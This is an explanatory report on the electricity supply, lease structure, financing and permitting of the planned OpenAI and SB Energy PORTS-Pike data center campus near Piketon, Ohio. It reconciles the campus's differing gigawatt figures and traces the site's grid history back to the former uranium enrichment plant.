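# Powering the OpenAI and SB Energy data center campus in southern Ohio

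## The campus, the lease and how its electricity is counted

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus is a planned group of data centers in Pike County in southern Ohio. In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to lease the buildings for 20 years to train AI models and run its products. At full size, the campus would draw about 10 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, or 10,000 megawatts (MW), more than almost any single site has ever used. Existing power lines can carry most of what the first stage needs in 2028. Later stages depend on power plants and transmission lines that don't exist yet.

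### The site and the parties

The campus lies just south of the village of Piketon, around a 3,700-acre federal property where the US government enriched uranium during the Cold War at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant. The plant was named after the city of Portsmouth, which POWER places down the Scioto River from the campus. The U.S. Department of Energy owns the property and is still decommissioning the plant. Most of the campus will probably stand next to the federal property, although the department presented the project in March 2026 as a data center at its own Portsmouth Site. In a notice to federal permitting officials, SB Energy, the developer, described a complex on about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reported that the company's later filing for a share sale puts a substantial majority of the buildings outside the federal property.

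SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers. Its operating assets in June 2026 were about 2.2 GW of solar power and batteries, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing*, and it had no data center running. SoftBank, the Japanese technology and investment conglomerate, is its majority owner, and OpenAI holds a small stake. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will supply all the computing hardware on the campus and guarantees part of the buildings' lease value.

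AEP Ohio is the region's utility and part of American Electric Power (AEP), according to EnergyTech's *DOE Partners with Softbank and AEP Ohio*. Its wires serve the site. PJM runs the power grid and the wholesale electricity market in Ohio, all or part of a dozen other states, and Washington, DC. PJM (2026) told Pennsylvania legislators that more than 67 million people live in the area it serves.

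### What OpenAI has leased

OpenAI announced the deal on August 17, 2026. It signed 17 leases, one for each planned building, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports. Together they cover about 8,024 MW of IT capacity, meaning the power available to the computers. Salley found the breakdown in SB Energy's registration statement, the document a company files with US securities regulators before it sells shares to the public. Nine buildings account for 4,248 MW and the other eight for 3,776 MW. Both groups average exactly 472 MW a building, so the plan appears to repeat one standard design 17 times.

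The split matters mainly for financing. Nvidia's guarantee covers the first nine buildings, whose capacity Nvidia rounds to 4.25 GW in its announcements, and Nvidia has an option to cover the other eight. Nvidia (2026) lists the capacity of those eight buildings as 3.75 GW, while SiliconANGLE, using the share-sale filing, lists it as 3.78 GW. The lower figure comes from subtracting 4.25 GW from a total rounded to 8 GW.

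Under the terms OpenAI (2026) described, construction runs through 2032 and SB Energy delivers capacity in stages, beginning with about 800 MW in 2028. OpenAI starts paying rent only as finished capacity becomes available, and it expects to fund the rent from revenue and money raised from investors. OpenAI also says the development depends on having the necessary infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing in place.

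Those conditions have some force because the contracts can be terminated. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that went through the amended filing in late November, reports that the leases give OpenAI termination rights tied to milestones. SB Energy can also terminate if the credit support it requires does not arrive on time. Because the leases are separate and rent begins only on delivery, the 8,024 MW is best read as the most OpenAI has agreed to take. How much it takes depends on how many buildings SB Energy finishes, and when.

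Pike County's officials have planned for the possibility of a smaller campus. The term sheet Pike County (2026) released for public comment on November 18 refers to "up to seventeen" buildings and would require the company to make annual payments in lieu of property tax only for the buildings it constructs. The county and SB Energy had not yet reached a definitive agreement.

Permitting was also incomplete in the autumn. Salley found applications to the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency for six large buildings near Bobo Road and one approved authorization for stormwater during construction, but no record that every proposed facility had final approval. According to Cape Fear Advisors, satellite images taken between October 27 and November 10 showed cleared land near the first two building footprints but no foundations.

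### Power, energy and rated output

Most of the confusion over the size of the project comes from units. Power is the rate at which something uses or produces electricity at a given moment, and engineers measure it in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A heater that draws one kilowatt (1,000 watts) for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household bill. A campus that draws 10 GW for one hour uses 10 gigawatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant draw of 10 GW comes to

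10 GW × 8,760 hours = 87,600 gigawatt-hours, or 87.6 terawatt-hours (TWh).

A power plant's size is also measured as power. Its rated output is the most it can produce when everything works. Its average output over a year is lower because operators shut plants down for maintenance, machines fail, solar panels produce nothing at night, and demand is lower at night than on a hot afternoon. Engineers call the ratio of average output to rated output the capacity factor.

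PJM's statistics show how much capacity and annual energy can differ. PJM lists 185,989 MW of generating capacity, which would produce about 1,629 TWh if it ran every hour of the year. The annual energy on the same list is 828 TWh, or 51 percent of that. Much of the fleet is needed only during the limited hours when demand is high.

Data centers tend to use power far more steadily than homes and offices do, so the campus would make up a larger share of PJM's annual energy than of its peak load (load is the power that customers draw at a given moment). Ten gigawatts is about 6 percent of the 165,563 MW that PJM gives as its peak load. Drawing power at that level all year would use 87.6 TWh, more than 10 percent of PJM's annual energy. The share of peak load affects whether the grid has enough power plants for the hour of highest demand, while the share of annual energy affects how much fuel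 those plants burn over a year.

### Reconciling 8, 10 and 10.4 gigawatts

Published accounts give the campus at least three sizes. OpenAI says it is about 8 GW. The U.S. Department of Energy, AEP (2026) in its March announcement, and SB Energy on its website all say 10 GW. Howland (2026) reported in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that AEP told investors in October its contracted large loads had risen 22 percent, to 84 GW, mainly because of a 10.4 GW data center that SB Energy is developing in Ohio.

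OpenAI has leased all 17 buildings listed in SB Energy's filing, and the county's term sheet allows no more than 17 and names no other tenant. These documents make it unlikely that OpenAI has taken only about four-fifths of a larger campus. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, read the earlier announcement that way, and its wording allowed that reading.

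More likely, the figures measure different things. OpenAI counts IT capacity, while the larger numbers are for total load, which is everything the campus would draw from the grid, including cooling, lighting and losses in its electrical equipment. *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), from SB Energy's lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis, describes a "10 GW data center" in which OpenAI is the customer for "8 IT-GW". Cape Fear Advisors also puts the full plan at about 10 GW at the meter. The 10 GW figure is probably 10.4 GW rounded for public use.

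Dividing AEP's figure by the IT capacity gives

10.4 GW ÷ 8.024 GW ≈ 1.30.

For each watt that reaches a computer, the contract therefore allows about 0.3 watts for everything else, or nearly 2.4 GW across the campus. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Nvidia's breaks this amount down, but several things could account for it.

Cooling probably accounts for some of the difference. OpenAI says the buildings will use closed-loop, air-cooled systems instead of cooling towers, which continuously consume water. Such systems save water but generally use more electricity, and they work hardest on the hottest days. Transformers, backup batteries and power supplies also lose some electricity as heat at each step between the high-voltage line and the chip. The developer may also have asked for spare capacity, since a customer that contracts for too little cannot simply take more later.

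The 1.3 ratio should therefore not be read as a measure of efficiency. The industry's usual measure, power usage effectiveness, also divides a facility's total consumption by that of its computers, but normally over a whole year, while a utility contract has to cover the hour of highest demand. A campus with a contract ratio of 1.3 could have a noticeably lower ratio averaged over the year.

The law firm Milbank (2026) describes another SB Energy data center, in Austin, Texas, with 70 MW of utility capacity for 50 MW of IT capacity, a ratio of 1.4. At that ratio the Ohio campus would need 11.2 GW. The Austin building is much smaller than PORTS-Pike and may use different cooling, so the comparison shows only that a ratio of 1.3 is not unusual for this developer.

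A second comparison shows how gigawatt figures can mislead when sources don't say what they cover. In January OpenAI (2026) announced a 1.2 GW lease with SB Energy for a site in Milam County, Texas. SB Energy lists its Milam data center at about 750 MW of "total capacity". The first figure is 1.6 times the second, a larger gap than cooling and losses would plausibly explain, so the two probably cover different stages or different parts of the site.

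Another 10 GW figure refers to generation. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that SB Energy has committed to build 10 GW of new generation, and Nvidia writes that at least 10 GW of generation "results in 8 IT-GW". This conversion is fine as a rough guide, but it treats the rated output of power plants as equal to the steady load of a campus. The version of the project that PJM will study has roughly 10 GW of load and about 10.2 GW of gas-fired plants, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*. If the campus drew its full 10.4 GW, those plants would fall slightly short even with every turbine running. Whenever a turbine stopped for repairs, the rest of the grid would have to make up the difference or the campus would have to use less.

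### Whether "5 gigawatts" and "4.25 gigawatts" are the same thing

The first stage has the same problem on a smaller scale. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a first phase of around 5 GW backed by Nvidia. Nvidia's figure is 4.25 GW of IT capacity. If the 5 GW figure is Nvidia's figure restated as total load, nine of the 17 buildings should account for about 5 GW at the meter. The table calculates the load of those nine by dividing the campus load evenly among the buildings.

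| Group | Buildings | IT capacity | Load if the campus draws 10 GW | Load if the campus draws 10.4 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 9 | 4.248 GW | 5.3 GW | 5.5 GW |
| Second group | 8 | 3.776 GW | 4.7 GW | 4.9 GW |
| Whole campus | 17 | 8.024 GW | 10.0 GW | 10.4 GW |

The match is loose, because "around 5" is a fair rounding of 5.3 but a poor one of 5.5. A figure of exactly 5.0 would require a ratio of total load to IT capacity of 1.18, well below the 1.30 in AEP's contract. The 5 is more likely half of a round 10, since Kanchwala also calls the first phase "the first half" of the site.

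Kanchwala's account gives Nvidia's maximum payment for the 5 GW phase as $105 billion, and SiliconANGLE gives the same maximum for 4.25 GW, so both describe the same nine buildings. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* once gives the guaranteed portion as "approximately 4 gigawatts". The appropriate range for planning the first group's power supply is 5.3 to 5.5 GW.

### Seven million homes

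Kanchwala also writes that the campus should generate enough energy to power seven million homes. The data centers will consume electricity, and the homes are only a comparison, but the comparison is reasonably accurate. A full year at 10 GW comes to 87.6 TWh, or about 12,500 kilowatt-hours for each of the seven million homes.

An average American home uses somewhat less than that, about 10,800 kilowatt-hours in 2022 according to the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency. The Ohio average is close to this. 87.6 TWh would cover about 8.1 million such homes. Seven million would use 75.6 TWh, an average draw of 8.6 GW. The claim is therefore about right if the finished campus draws 86 percent of 10 GW on average, and a little low if it draws more.

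Other press reports convert gigawatts to homes differently. A Bloomberg story carried in Energy Connects' *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026) equates one gigawatt with roughly 750,000 homes, which would put the campus's 10 GW at 7.5 million homes. The Columbus Dispatch (2024) described 600 MW of data centers in central Ohio as enough for as many as 250,000 homes. At that rate, 10 GW would serve about 4.2 million. The Dispatch figure allows each home 2.4 kilowatts, nearly twice Bloomberg's 1.3, and may reflect household use at a busy hour. Homes use more power on a hot afternoon than they do on average over a year, so the same 10 GW covers fewer of them at that time.

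The 2020 census counted about 5.2 million homes in Ohio, some of them vacant. If each used the national average for household electricity, together they would use about 57 TWh a year. A campus drawing 10 GW around the clock would use roughly 50% more.

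## What SB Energy will build, own and pay for

SB Energy started in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and has since raised nearly $8 billion in project financing, according to its *Proven Execution*. It turned to data centers only in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, which Latitude Media (2026) describes as a firm that builds and operates data centers. PORTS-Pike would have more than ten times the IT capacity of the largest data center SB Energy is now building.

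### From solar farms to data centers

SB Energy's 2.2 GW of operating capacity in June 2026 consisted entirely of solar farms and batteries in California and Texas. SiliconANGLE reports that one of the solar farms, a 900 MW site in Texas, supplies a Google data center. The company therefore has experience selling power to data centers, but it has never run a data center or a gas plant. Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* lists 223 employees, so contractors will have to do most of the work in Ohio.

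New investors financed the change of direction. In January 2026, OpenAI and SoftBank agreed to invest $500 million each in SB Energy, according to Energy Connects, and OpenAI chose the company to build its data center in Milam County, Texas. Energy Connects' *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026) reported that by May SB Energy had raised more than $1.8 billion within a year from OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Ares Management. Nvidia announced a $1.5 billion investment in August.

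SB Energy has two data centers under construction, both in Texas. The company calls the smaller one, in Austin, the Cosmos Technology Campus. A company tied to SB Energy bought the site, a former 3M office and laboratory complex, in March 2026, according to *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (Haaland, 2026). A SoftBank affiliate will rent the first 50 MW of IT capacity for 15 years, for about $2.5 billion in total. SB Energy expects to earn its first data center revenue there in late 2026.

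The larger project is OpenAI's data center in Milam County. Its IT capacity is 753 MW, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the amended share-sale filing of November 19. That is about 1.6 times the capacity of a single PORTS-Pike building, so Milam will be the best early evidence of whether SB Energy can build at the scale the Ohio campus requires.

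The two Texas projects total about 0.8 GW. They are the "about 800 megawatts" that SB Energy is reported to have under construction, and only coincidentally match the 800 MW that OpenAI expects in Ohio in 2028. SB Energy classifies all 8.0 GW of PORTS-Pike as contracted but not yet under construction.

SB Energy also lists data center sites in Borden County (about 840 MW) and Scurry County (about 900 MW) on its website, but Quartr's list of contracted projects includes neither. The company also says on its website that it expects to deliver "multi-gigawatts of data centers by 2027". That target looks out of reach, because 0.8 GW is under construction and nothing is due in Ohio before 2028.

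### Who builds the data centers and who builds the power plants

At PORTS-Pike, SB Energy is responsible for the data centers, including the electrical and cooling equipment and the racks that hold the servers. The tenant provides the servers and chips. SB Energy has also promised to pay for the new transmission lines the campus needs.

SB Energy says in its registration statement that it does "not expect to own or operate the gas-fired generation facilities". Another SoftBank affiliate, which is not a subsidiary of SB Energy, is developing them. The plan is for the US government to own the plants and Japan to finance them. According to Latitude Media, SB Energy disclosed that the plants had no financing or contracts and were not under construction when it filed. SB Energy left the plants' permits to whoever develops and owns them.

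Other public statements described a larger role for SB Energy. In February the company announced plans for a 9.2 GW gas plant. In March the U.S. Department of Energy described SB Energy as the company that would build 10 GW of new generation. In its notice to federal permitting officials, SB Energy listed new gas generation as part of the project. As late as August 17, in a joint announcement with Nvidia, it said "SB Energy and SoftBank" would build at least 10 GW.

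The registration statement deserves more weight than the announcements. Under US securities law, investors can sue a company over false or misleading statements in that document, so SB Energy's lawyers have good reason to separate the company from the rest of SoftBank's group there, even if press releases present them as one. SB Energy's filing also differed sharply from its public statements about the Austin project. Its spokesperson repeatedly suggested to Haaland's newspaper that the site would not be a data center, and still described it as a research and development center in late August. Days later, SB Energy called it a data center dozens of times in the filing.

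SB Energy writes in the filing that it is investing in the early development of large gas plants to supply its data centers, but it does not say whether any of that spending is in Ohio. It may have some money in the gas program even though it doesn't expect to own the plants.

The split makes SB Energy's income depend on power plants it does not control. OpenAI pays rent only on finished capacity. If the plants are late and the grid cannot make up the difference, SB Energy could have nearly complete buildings and loans to repay but no rent. OpenAI could also leave if SB Energy missed its lease milestones. SB Energy could seek compensation from the plants' developer only if a contract provided for it.

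SoftBank is SB Energy's majority owner and the plant developer's parent, so it can coordinate the schedules for the buildings and the plants, and it has a strong incentive to. But if SoftBank ran short of money, both could stall at once. Anyone who buys SB Energy's shares would take on that risk without any say over the plants.

The buildings might still have power if the gas plant is late. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* summarizes Nvidia's guarantee contract, which refers to a power purchase agreement and a transmission agreement. A "Power Affiliate" is to make a commitment to a "GridCo", probably AEP Ohio or a related company, to ensure that the network upgrades needed for "retail electricity supply" are completed. Retail supply normally means electricity that a customer buys through the utility's wires, wherever it is generated. In that case, the campus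 would remain a grid customer, and other plants in PJM could supply it if they had power to spare.

### The backlog and the cost of earning it

SB Energy reports a backlog of $439 billion, which is the revenue it expects from signed contracts. That is more than 3,000 times its revenue in the first half of 2026, which was $138.7 million and came almost entirely from energy projects.

About $9 billion of the backlog comes from outside the data center business, and the rest includes Milam and Cosmos as well as Ohio. 卜's *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻*, a Chinese-language account of *New York Times* reporting, instead presents the whole backlog as rent from Ohio. If rent is proportional to IT capacity, the Ohio leases would account for about $390 billion, or $19.5 billion a year for 20 years once every building is in service.

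SB Energy has to spend a great deal before it can collect that rent. According to Quartr, it estimates the capital cost of delivering the backlog at $176 billion over about six years, including $173 billion for data centers. Spreading the $173 billion evenly over the three contracted projects gives

$173 billion ÷ 8.83 GW ≈ $19.6 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity.

Some of the Texas spending has already happened, so the Ohio figure may be higher. If all $173 billion were for PORTS-Pike, the cost would be $21.6 billion per gigawatt. A standard 472 MW building therefore costs roughly $9 billion to $10 billion, presumably without the servers, since tenants supply those.

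The company's own resources are small by comparison. At the end of September it had $997 million in unrestricted cash, about a tenth of the cost of one building, and another $1.16 billion restricted to particular purposes. It had $4.6 billion of debt, of which $1.2 billion was due within a year. The solar business cannot finance the campus either. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $177.1 million, which implies only about $38 million in the third quarter, less than half the figure a year earlier.

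Most of the money will have to come from lenders. Even if they covered 80 percent of the data center spending, SB Energy would need about $35 billion from shareholders and other sources. At the rent estimated above, a building would take eight or nine years to earn back its construction cost, before interest and operating expenses. A building that opened in 2028 would reach that point in 2036 or 2037, so repayment of the loans depends heavily on OpenAI's ability to keep paying rent.

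### The warrants that SB Energy gave OpenAI

OpenAI also owns shares in SB Energy, its landlord, and holds warrants to buy more at a set price. SB Energy granted the warrants in January 2026 to secure OpenAI as the main tenant at Milam County. They were not part of the later Ohio deal. w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026) gives their estimated value as $3.6 billion in January and $5.5 billion at the end of June.

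SB Energy lost $3.21 billion in the first half of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). TechRepublic attributes the wider loss largely to changes in the estimated value of the warrants. The warrants give the right to buy SB Energy's shares at a fixed price, so they become more valuable when the shares do. The company has to record that increase as a loss, even though it pays out no cash.

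The loss attributable to shareholders for the first nine months was $1.91 billion. Of that, $1.20 billion came from changes in the value of the warrants and $594 million from shares and options for staff. Without these noncash items, the loss would have been $117 million. The warrants rose in value by $1.9 billion between January and June, more than the charge for the full nine months, which suggests that the estimated value of the company fell over the summer.

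SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount for its tenant and will deduct their value from its reported rent revenue over the term of the Milam leases. If OpenAI uses them to buy shares, other shareholders will own a smaller part of the company. The warrants also give OpenAI an interest in a successful stock offering, because some of them unlock when SB Energy sets the offering's price.

### Nvidia's guarantee

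Lenders to the Ohio campus have to judge whether OpenAI will still be paying rent in the 2030s. OpenAI lacks the credit rating that would reassure many of them, so Nvidia has agreed to cover part of the loss if OpenAI fails to pay. The guarantee supports what Nvidia calls "land, power and shell", meaning the site, its electricity supply and the building around the computers.

The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* explains when Nvidia would have to pay, based on its August 17 filing with US securities regulators. OpenAI must first default on a lease or become insolvent. SB Energy must then try to rent the building to someone else at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell it. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall. If a building's guaranteed value were $11 billion and SB Energy could sell it for only $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $4 billion.

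Nvidia can also choose among several remedies: taking over the lease, requiring SB Energy to find a new tenant, starting a sale or letting the lease end. It can postpone the decision for up to a year while it covers the project's costs. Taking over the lease might appeal to Nvidia if its chips were still in demand, because it could then pass the building to another of its customers.

The Next Web contrasts rent and buildings a little too sharply. Nvidia's quarterly report for the period ending July 26 describes the guarantees as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments" (Nvidia, 2026). According to The Energy Mag, the guaranteed minimum value in the contract is calculated from the costs of the data center, its power and its transmission. The calculation is therefore based on both what OpenAI would have paid and what the project cost, while the amount Nvidia finally owes depends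 on what SB Energy can recover from the building.

At the construction costs estimated above, the nine buildings that Nvidia supports would cost between $83 billion and $92 billion. The higher $105 billion cap on Nvidia's total obligation is consistent with a guarantee that also covers power and transmission. Nvidia would lose close to that amount only if OpenAI failed when most of the buildings were finished and hardly anyone else wanted them.

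The guarantee does little to protect the project against late construction or late power, because Nvidia's obligation for each lease generally starts only when the lease does, and SB Energy must first meet the conditions for a building to be ready for service. The table shows how this works in different cases.

| What happens | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|
| SB Energy finishes a building late | Nvidia owes nothing, because the guarantee has not taken effect |
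| OpenAI defaults after its lease begins | Nvidia pays the shortfall after a new lease or a sale, up to the cap |
| OpenAI ends a lease under its own termination rights | The guarantee for that lease expires |
| OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating | The guarantee ends, and lenders rely on OpenAI alone |

Nvidia's guarantee can therefore make lenders more comfortable with OpenAI as a tenant, but lenders still have to trust SB Energy to build the campus and the power suppliers to deliver electricity. If the gas plants were so late that OpenAI left under a milestone clause, the guarantee would expire just as SB Energy lost its tenant.

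Nvidia's guarantee indicates that it expects the first group of data centers to enter service between 2028 and 2030. All nine would draw 5.3 to 5.5 GW at full contract load, several times the amount planned for 2028. New plants and lines would have to follow the first stage within about two years, or the rest of the grid would have to supply the difference.

Nvidia's exposure rises as SB Energy completes buildings and falls as OpenAI makes its payments. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays under the guarantee, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent, which is one of the two events that trigger the guarantee. In return, Nvidia gets a site that will use its hardware almost exclusively. Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment in the first nine buildings could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, so its possible sales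 exceed its largest possible payout.

Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reports that Nvidia had considered a much larger guarantee, of roughly $250 billion, which The Next Web says would have covered the whole campus. Nvidia alone decides whether to use its option on the other eight buildings. If it declines, OpenAI will probably have to find another guarantor or risk losing those leases. Financing for those eight buildings, which total 3.8 GW, is therefore much less certain than for the first group.

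### The delayed stock offering

SB Energy hoped to raise part of its share of the money through an initial public offering. It announced in May that it would submit a confidential draft registration statement to regulators, and it published the statement around September 1. It applied to list on Nasdaq but did not give a price range or the number of shares. Latitude Media put the reported fundraising target at $5 billion to $7 billion. According to press reports, the company was seeking a valuation of more than $50 billion.

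SB Energy planned the offering for September but moved it to the second half of October, reportedly because the banks could not find enough buyers within the price range that the company and its advisers wanted. The company had tried to reassure investors with a call in which OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and its head of infrastructure, Sachin Katti, discussed the Ohio project. Many investors remained uneasy about paying so much for a company that had never operated a data center.

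The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported on October 22 that SB Energy might delay its IPO again, until December or the following year. 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者* (2026) connects the possible delay to a wider loss of interest in data center stocks. Yields on some bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had risen sharply, and the Australian cloud provider Firmus had withdrawn its own offering earlier that month.

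SB Energy is still pursuing the offering. On November 19, it filed an amended registration statement that included third-quarter results. It remained private in early December and cannot sell the shares until its registration takes effect.

The delay also holds back half of Nvidia's investment, which consists of two $1.5 billion parts. The first is a prepaid forward, a contract in which the buyer pays first and receives shares later. The second is a purchase of shares alongside the public offering, so that money will not arrive until the offering takes place. According to one report, Nvidia had cut its planned investment from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, but Quartr's summary of the November filing still includes both parts.

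Even a successful offering would finance only a small part of the campus. Together with both of Nvidia's payments, it would raise $8 billion to $10 billion, about the cost of one building. It would help more by making it easier to borrow, since lenders usually want owners to put in money of their own. SB Energy has kept broad discretion over how it uses the proceeds. If they fall short, it will give priority to operating needs and projects it has already committed to, and buyers have no assurance that their money will go to Ohio. If the offering is delayed for long, SoftBank would probably have to choose between investing more itself, raising capital on worse terms and building more slowly.

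### Land, permits and site work

The campus spans private land and federal land leased from the Department of Energy, but SB Energy's main federal permit application is for the private land. Construction there needs an individual permit from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which regulates work in many wetlands and streams under the Clean Water Act. In its notice, SB Energy asked for no permitting help from the Department of Energy "at this time". Work on the private land may therefore not have to wait for every decision about the former uranium plant.

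The Corps has general permits for projects that do little damage. For commercial developments, these usually allow the loss of no more than half an acre of wetland or stream. A project that exceeds the limit needs an individual permit, and the Corps then invites public comment, examines the environmental effects and considers whether the developer could build in a less damaging way. SB Energy's request for an individual permit suggests that it expects to exceed the limits for a general one.

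The Corps cannot issue such a permit unless the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency certifies that the work will meet the state's water quality standards or waives its right to do so. The agency also separately regulates wetlands that fall outside federal protection. The stormwater authorization that Salley found does not allow SB Energy to fill wetlands.

SB Energy sent its notice under FAST-41, a program Congress created in 2015 to coordinate permits for large infrastructure projects. When the program accepts a project, the agencies involved agree on a timetable and publish it, which makes delays easier to see. The agencies still apply the same environmental standards and can refuse a permit.

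PORTS-Pike is well behind SB Energy's Texas projects in permitting and construction. SB Energy states in its filing that Cosmos has all the material permits it needs for construction, but describes the Ohio campus as still under development. No foundations were visible there in satellite images from early November, when SB Energy had a little over two years left to put its first buildings into service before the end of 2028.

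Pike County's income from the campus also depends on how much of it SB Energy completes. Under the November term sheet, if SB Energy built only the nine buildings that Nvidia supports, the county would receive no annual payments for the other eight.

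## The first 800 megawatts from the existing grid

OpenAI expects the first 800 MW of the campus to become available in 2028, "largely using existing AEP infrastructure". Few rural places could connect a customer of that size so soon. Piketon probably can, because the former uranium plant there already has a substation on AEP's highest-voltage network. AEP would still have to build a new station and several short lines, and the electricity would have to come from power plants elsewhere.

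### How the enrichment plant got its power

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. To raise the share of uranium-235, operators at the Portsmouth plant pumped a gas, uranium hexafluoride, against porous barriers. Molecules containing the lighter isotope move a little faster, so slightly more of them pass through. The best possible gain from one barrier depends on the weights of the two molecules, 352 and 349:

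√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

Each stage could therefore raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 percent. At that rate, getting from 0.7 percent to 90 percent takes almost 1,700 stages in a row, and real barriers perform worse. The gas loses pressure at every barrier, so an electric compressor has to push it into the next stage. The compressors used most of the plant's electricity and ran day and night, like a data center's computers.

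The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear weapons complex, chose the site in August 1952, according to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Plant History*. The region did not have enough power plants to supply it, so local utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) to do so. Two weeks later, in its October contract with the government, OVEC (1952) recorded that the site would need power "in a large amount which is not now available".

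The Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) built two coal plants, Kyger Creek at Cheshire, Ohio, and Clifty Creek at Madison, Indiana. Both began operating in 1955, and OVEC says they were then the largest power plants private industry had ever built. OVEC rates them at 1,086 MW and 1,304 MW, or 2,390 MW together. They are connected by 705 circuit miles of 345-kilovolt (kV) line.

Two switchyards at the enrichment plant received the power and lowered its voltage. Together they could supply up to 2,200 MW, according to the PORTS Virtual Museum's *X-533 Electrical Switchyard*. The plant's highest metered demand may have been lower. OpenAI's first 800 MW is about 36 percent of the switchyards' capacity, and the finished campus, at 10.4 GW, would draw nearly five times that capacity.

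### What happened to the power and the lines

The Department of Energy gave notice in September 2000 that it would end its contract with OVEC. Enrichment stopped in 2001, and the contract ended in April 2003. Since then, all the output of the two coal plants has been available to the utilities that sponsor OVEC, under an agreement that runs until June 2040. Three AEP utilities hold rights to about 43 percent of it, or a little over 1,000 MW. That would be enough for the first stage, but it is not spare power, because AEP and its customers have had it for more than 20 years.

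Operators shut down X-533, one of the site's two switchyards, in 2008, and the government demolished it in 2011. The other, X-530, stayed in service. *PORTS Site Assets Electric Grid* (2019), a brochure from the Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative, a local redevelopment group, lists five 345-kV lines into X-530 with a combined design capacity of 4,860 MW.

That number is the sum of what the lines could carry if each ran at its limit, and the campus could not use all of it. Grid operators never load every line to its limit, because when one fails, its power shifts at once to the others. Some of the capacity also carries power passing through to customers elsewhere.

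The federal site no longer needs that much power. The Department of Energy's *Environmental Evaluation Checklist* (2020) describes a plan to bypass the high-voltage part of X-530 and take power at 138 kV from Arboles, a new AEP substation. The four circuits in that plan could together carry about 220 MW, a tenth of what the old switchyards could provide. AEP has since built Arboles. The department's *Easement for American Electrical Power* (2026) covers five more 138-kV lines on the federal property, starting from Arboles.

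Public documents do not show where all five of the older 345-kV lines end today. Infrasure's *Kyger Creek*, a summary of one entry in PJM's queue of proposed power plants, describes a solar farm that would connect to a 345-kV line between Kyger Creek and Don Marquis, AEP's own substation at the site. At least one line from the old coal plant therefore appears to run to AEP's substation.

### A new station near Don Marquis

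The Don Marquis substation is in the northwest of the federal property. Its transformers connect AEP's 345-kV lines to the company's 765-kV lines, the highest voltage class in the United States. One 765-kV line can carry several gigawatts, so a substation on that network can draw on power plants across a wide area.

In April 2026, AEP presented a plan to PJM's transmission planning committee for a customer that wanted 800 MW near Piketon by December 2027. According to PJM's *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2026), the work would cost $156.6 million.

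| New equipment | Purpose | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four circuit breakers at Don Marquis | Connect and protect two outgoing lines | $9.1 million |
| Two 345-kV lines, 1.8 miles each | Carry power from Don Marquis to the new Monza station | $15.0 million |
| Monza switching station | Routes power to the customer and steadies the voltage | $131.5 million |
| Two 345-kV feeds, 0.2 miles each | Carry power from Monza to the customer | $1.0 million |

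Most of the money would go to Monza. Its six breakers would form a ring, so AEP could isolate a faulty section while the rest kept working. The station would also have a STATCOM, an electronic device that corrects the voltage within a fraction of a second. This is useful for AI data centers because thousands of their chips can start or stop working at the same time.

AEP did not name the customer, but it is very probably SB Energy. The amount of power, the village and the timing all match OpenAI's first stage. The station names also fit, since Monza and Baku are both Formula One circuits, and Baku is AEP's name for the substation that will later bring 765-kV lines to the campus. If the customer is SB Energy, OpenAI's word "largely" is fair, because Monza and its lines would cost less than 4 percent of the $4.2 billion that AEP plans to spend on new transmission for the full campus.

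AEP proposed two lines so the customer would keep its supply if one failed. The older 345-kV lines into X-530 average 972 MW of design capacity each, which suggests a single line of this kind could carry all 800 MW. But both new lines would start at Don Marquis, so an outage of the whole substation would cut off the first stage. For the later stages, AEP Ohio's *Piketon Area Improvements Project* calls for multiple power sources.

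The spare capacity at Don Marquis is harder to establish. AEP's plan gives no figure for it. The redevelopment group's brochure lists a 765/345-kV transformer with a rating equivalent to about 10,000 MW, which is probably a mistake because the brochure gives only about 8,000 MW for all the lines into the substation. The correct rating matters because power from the 765-kV lines has to pass through a transformer to reach Monza.

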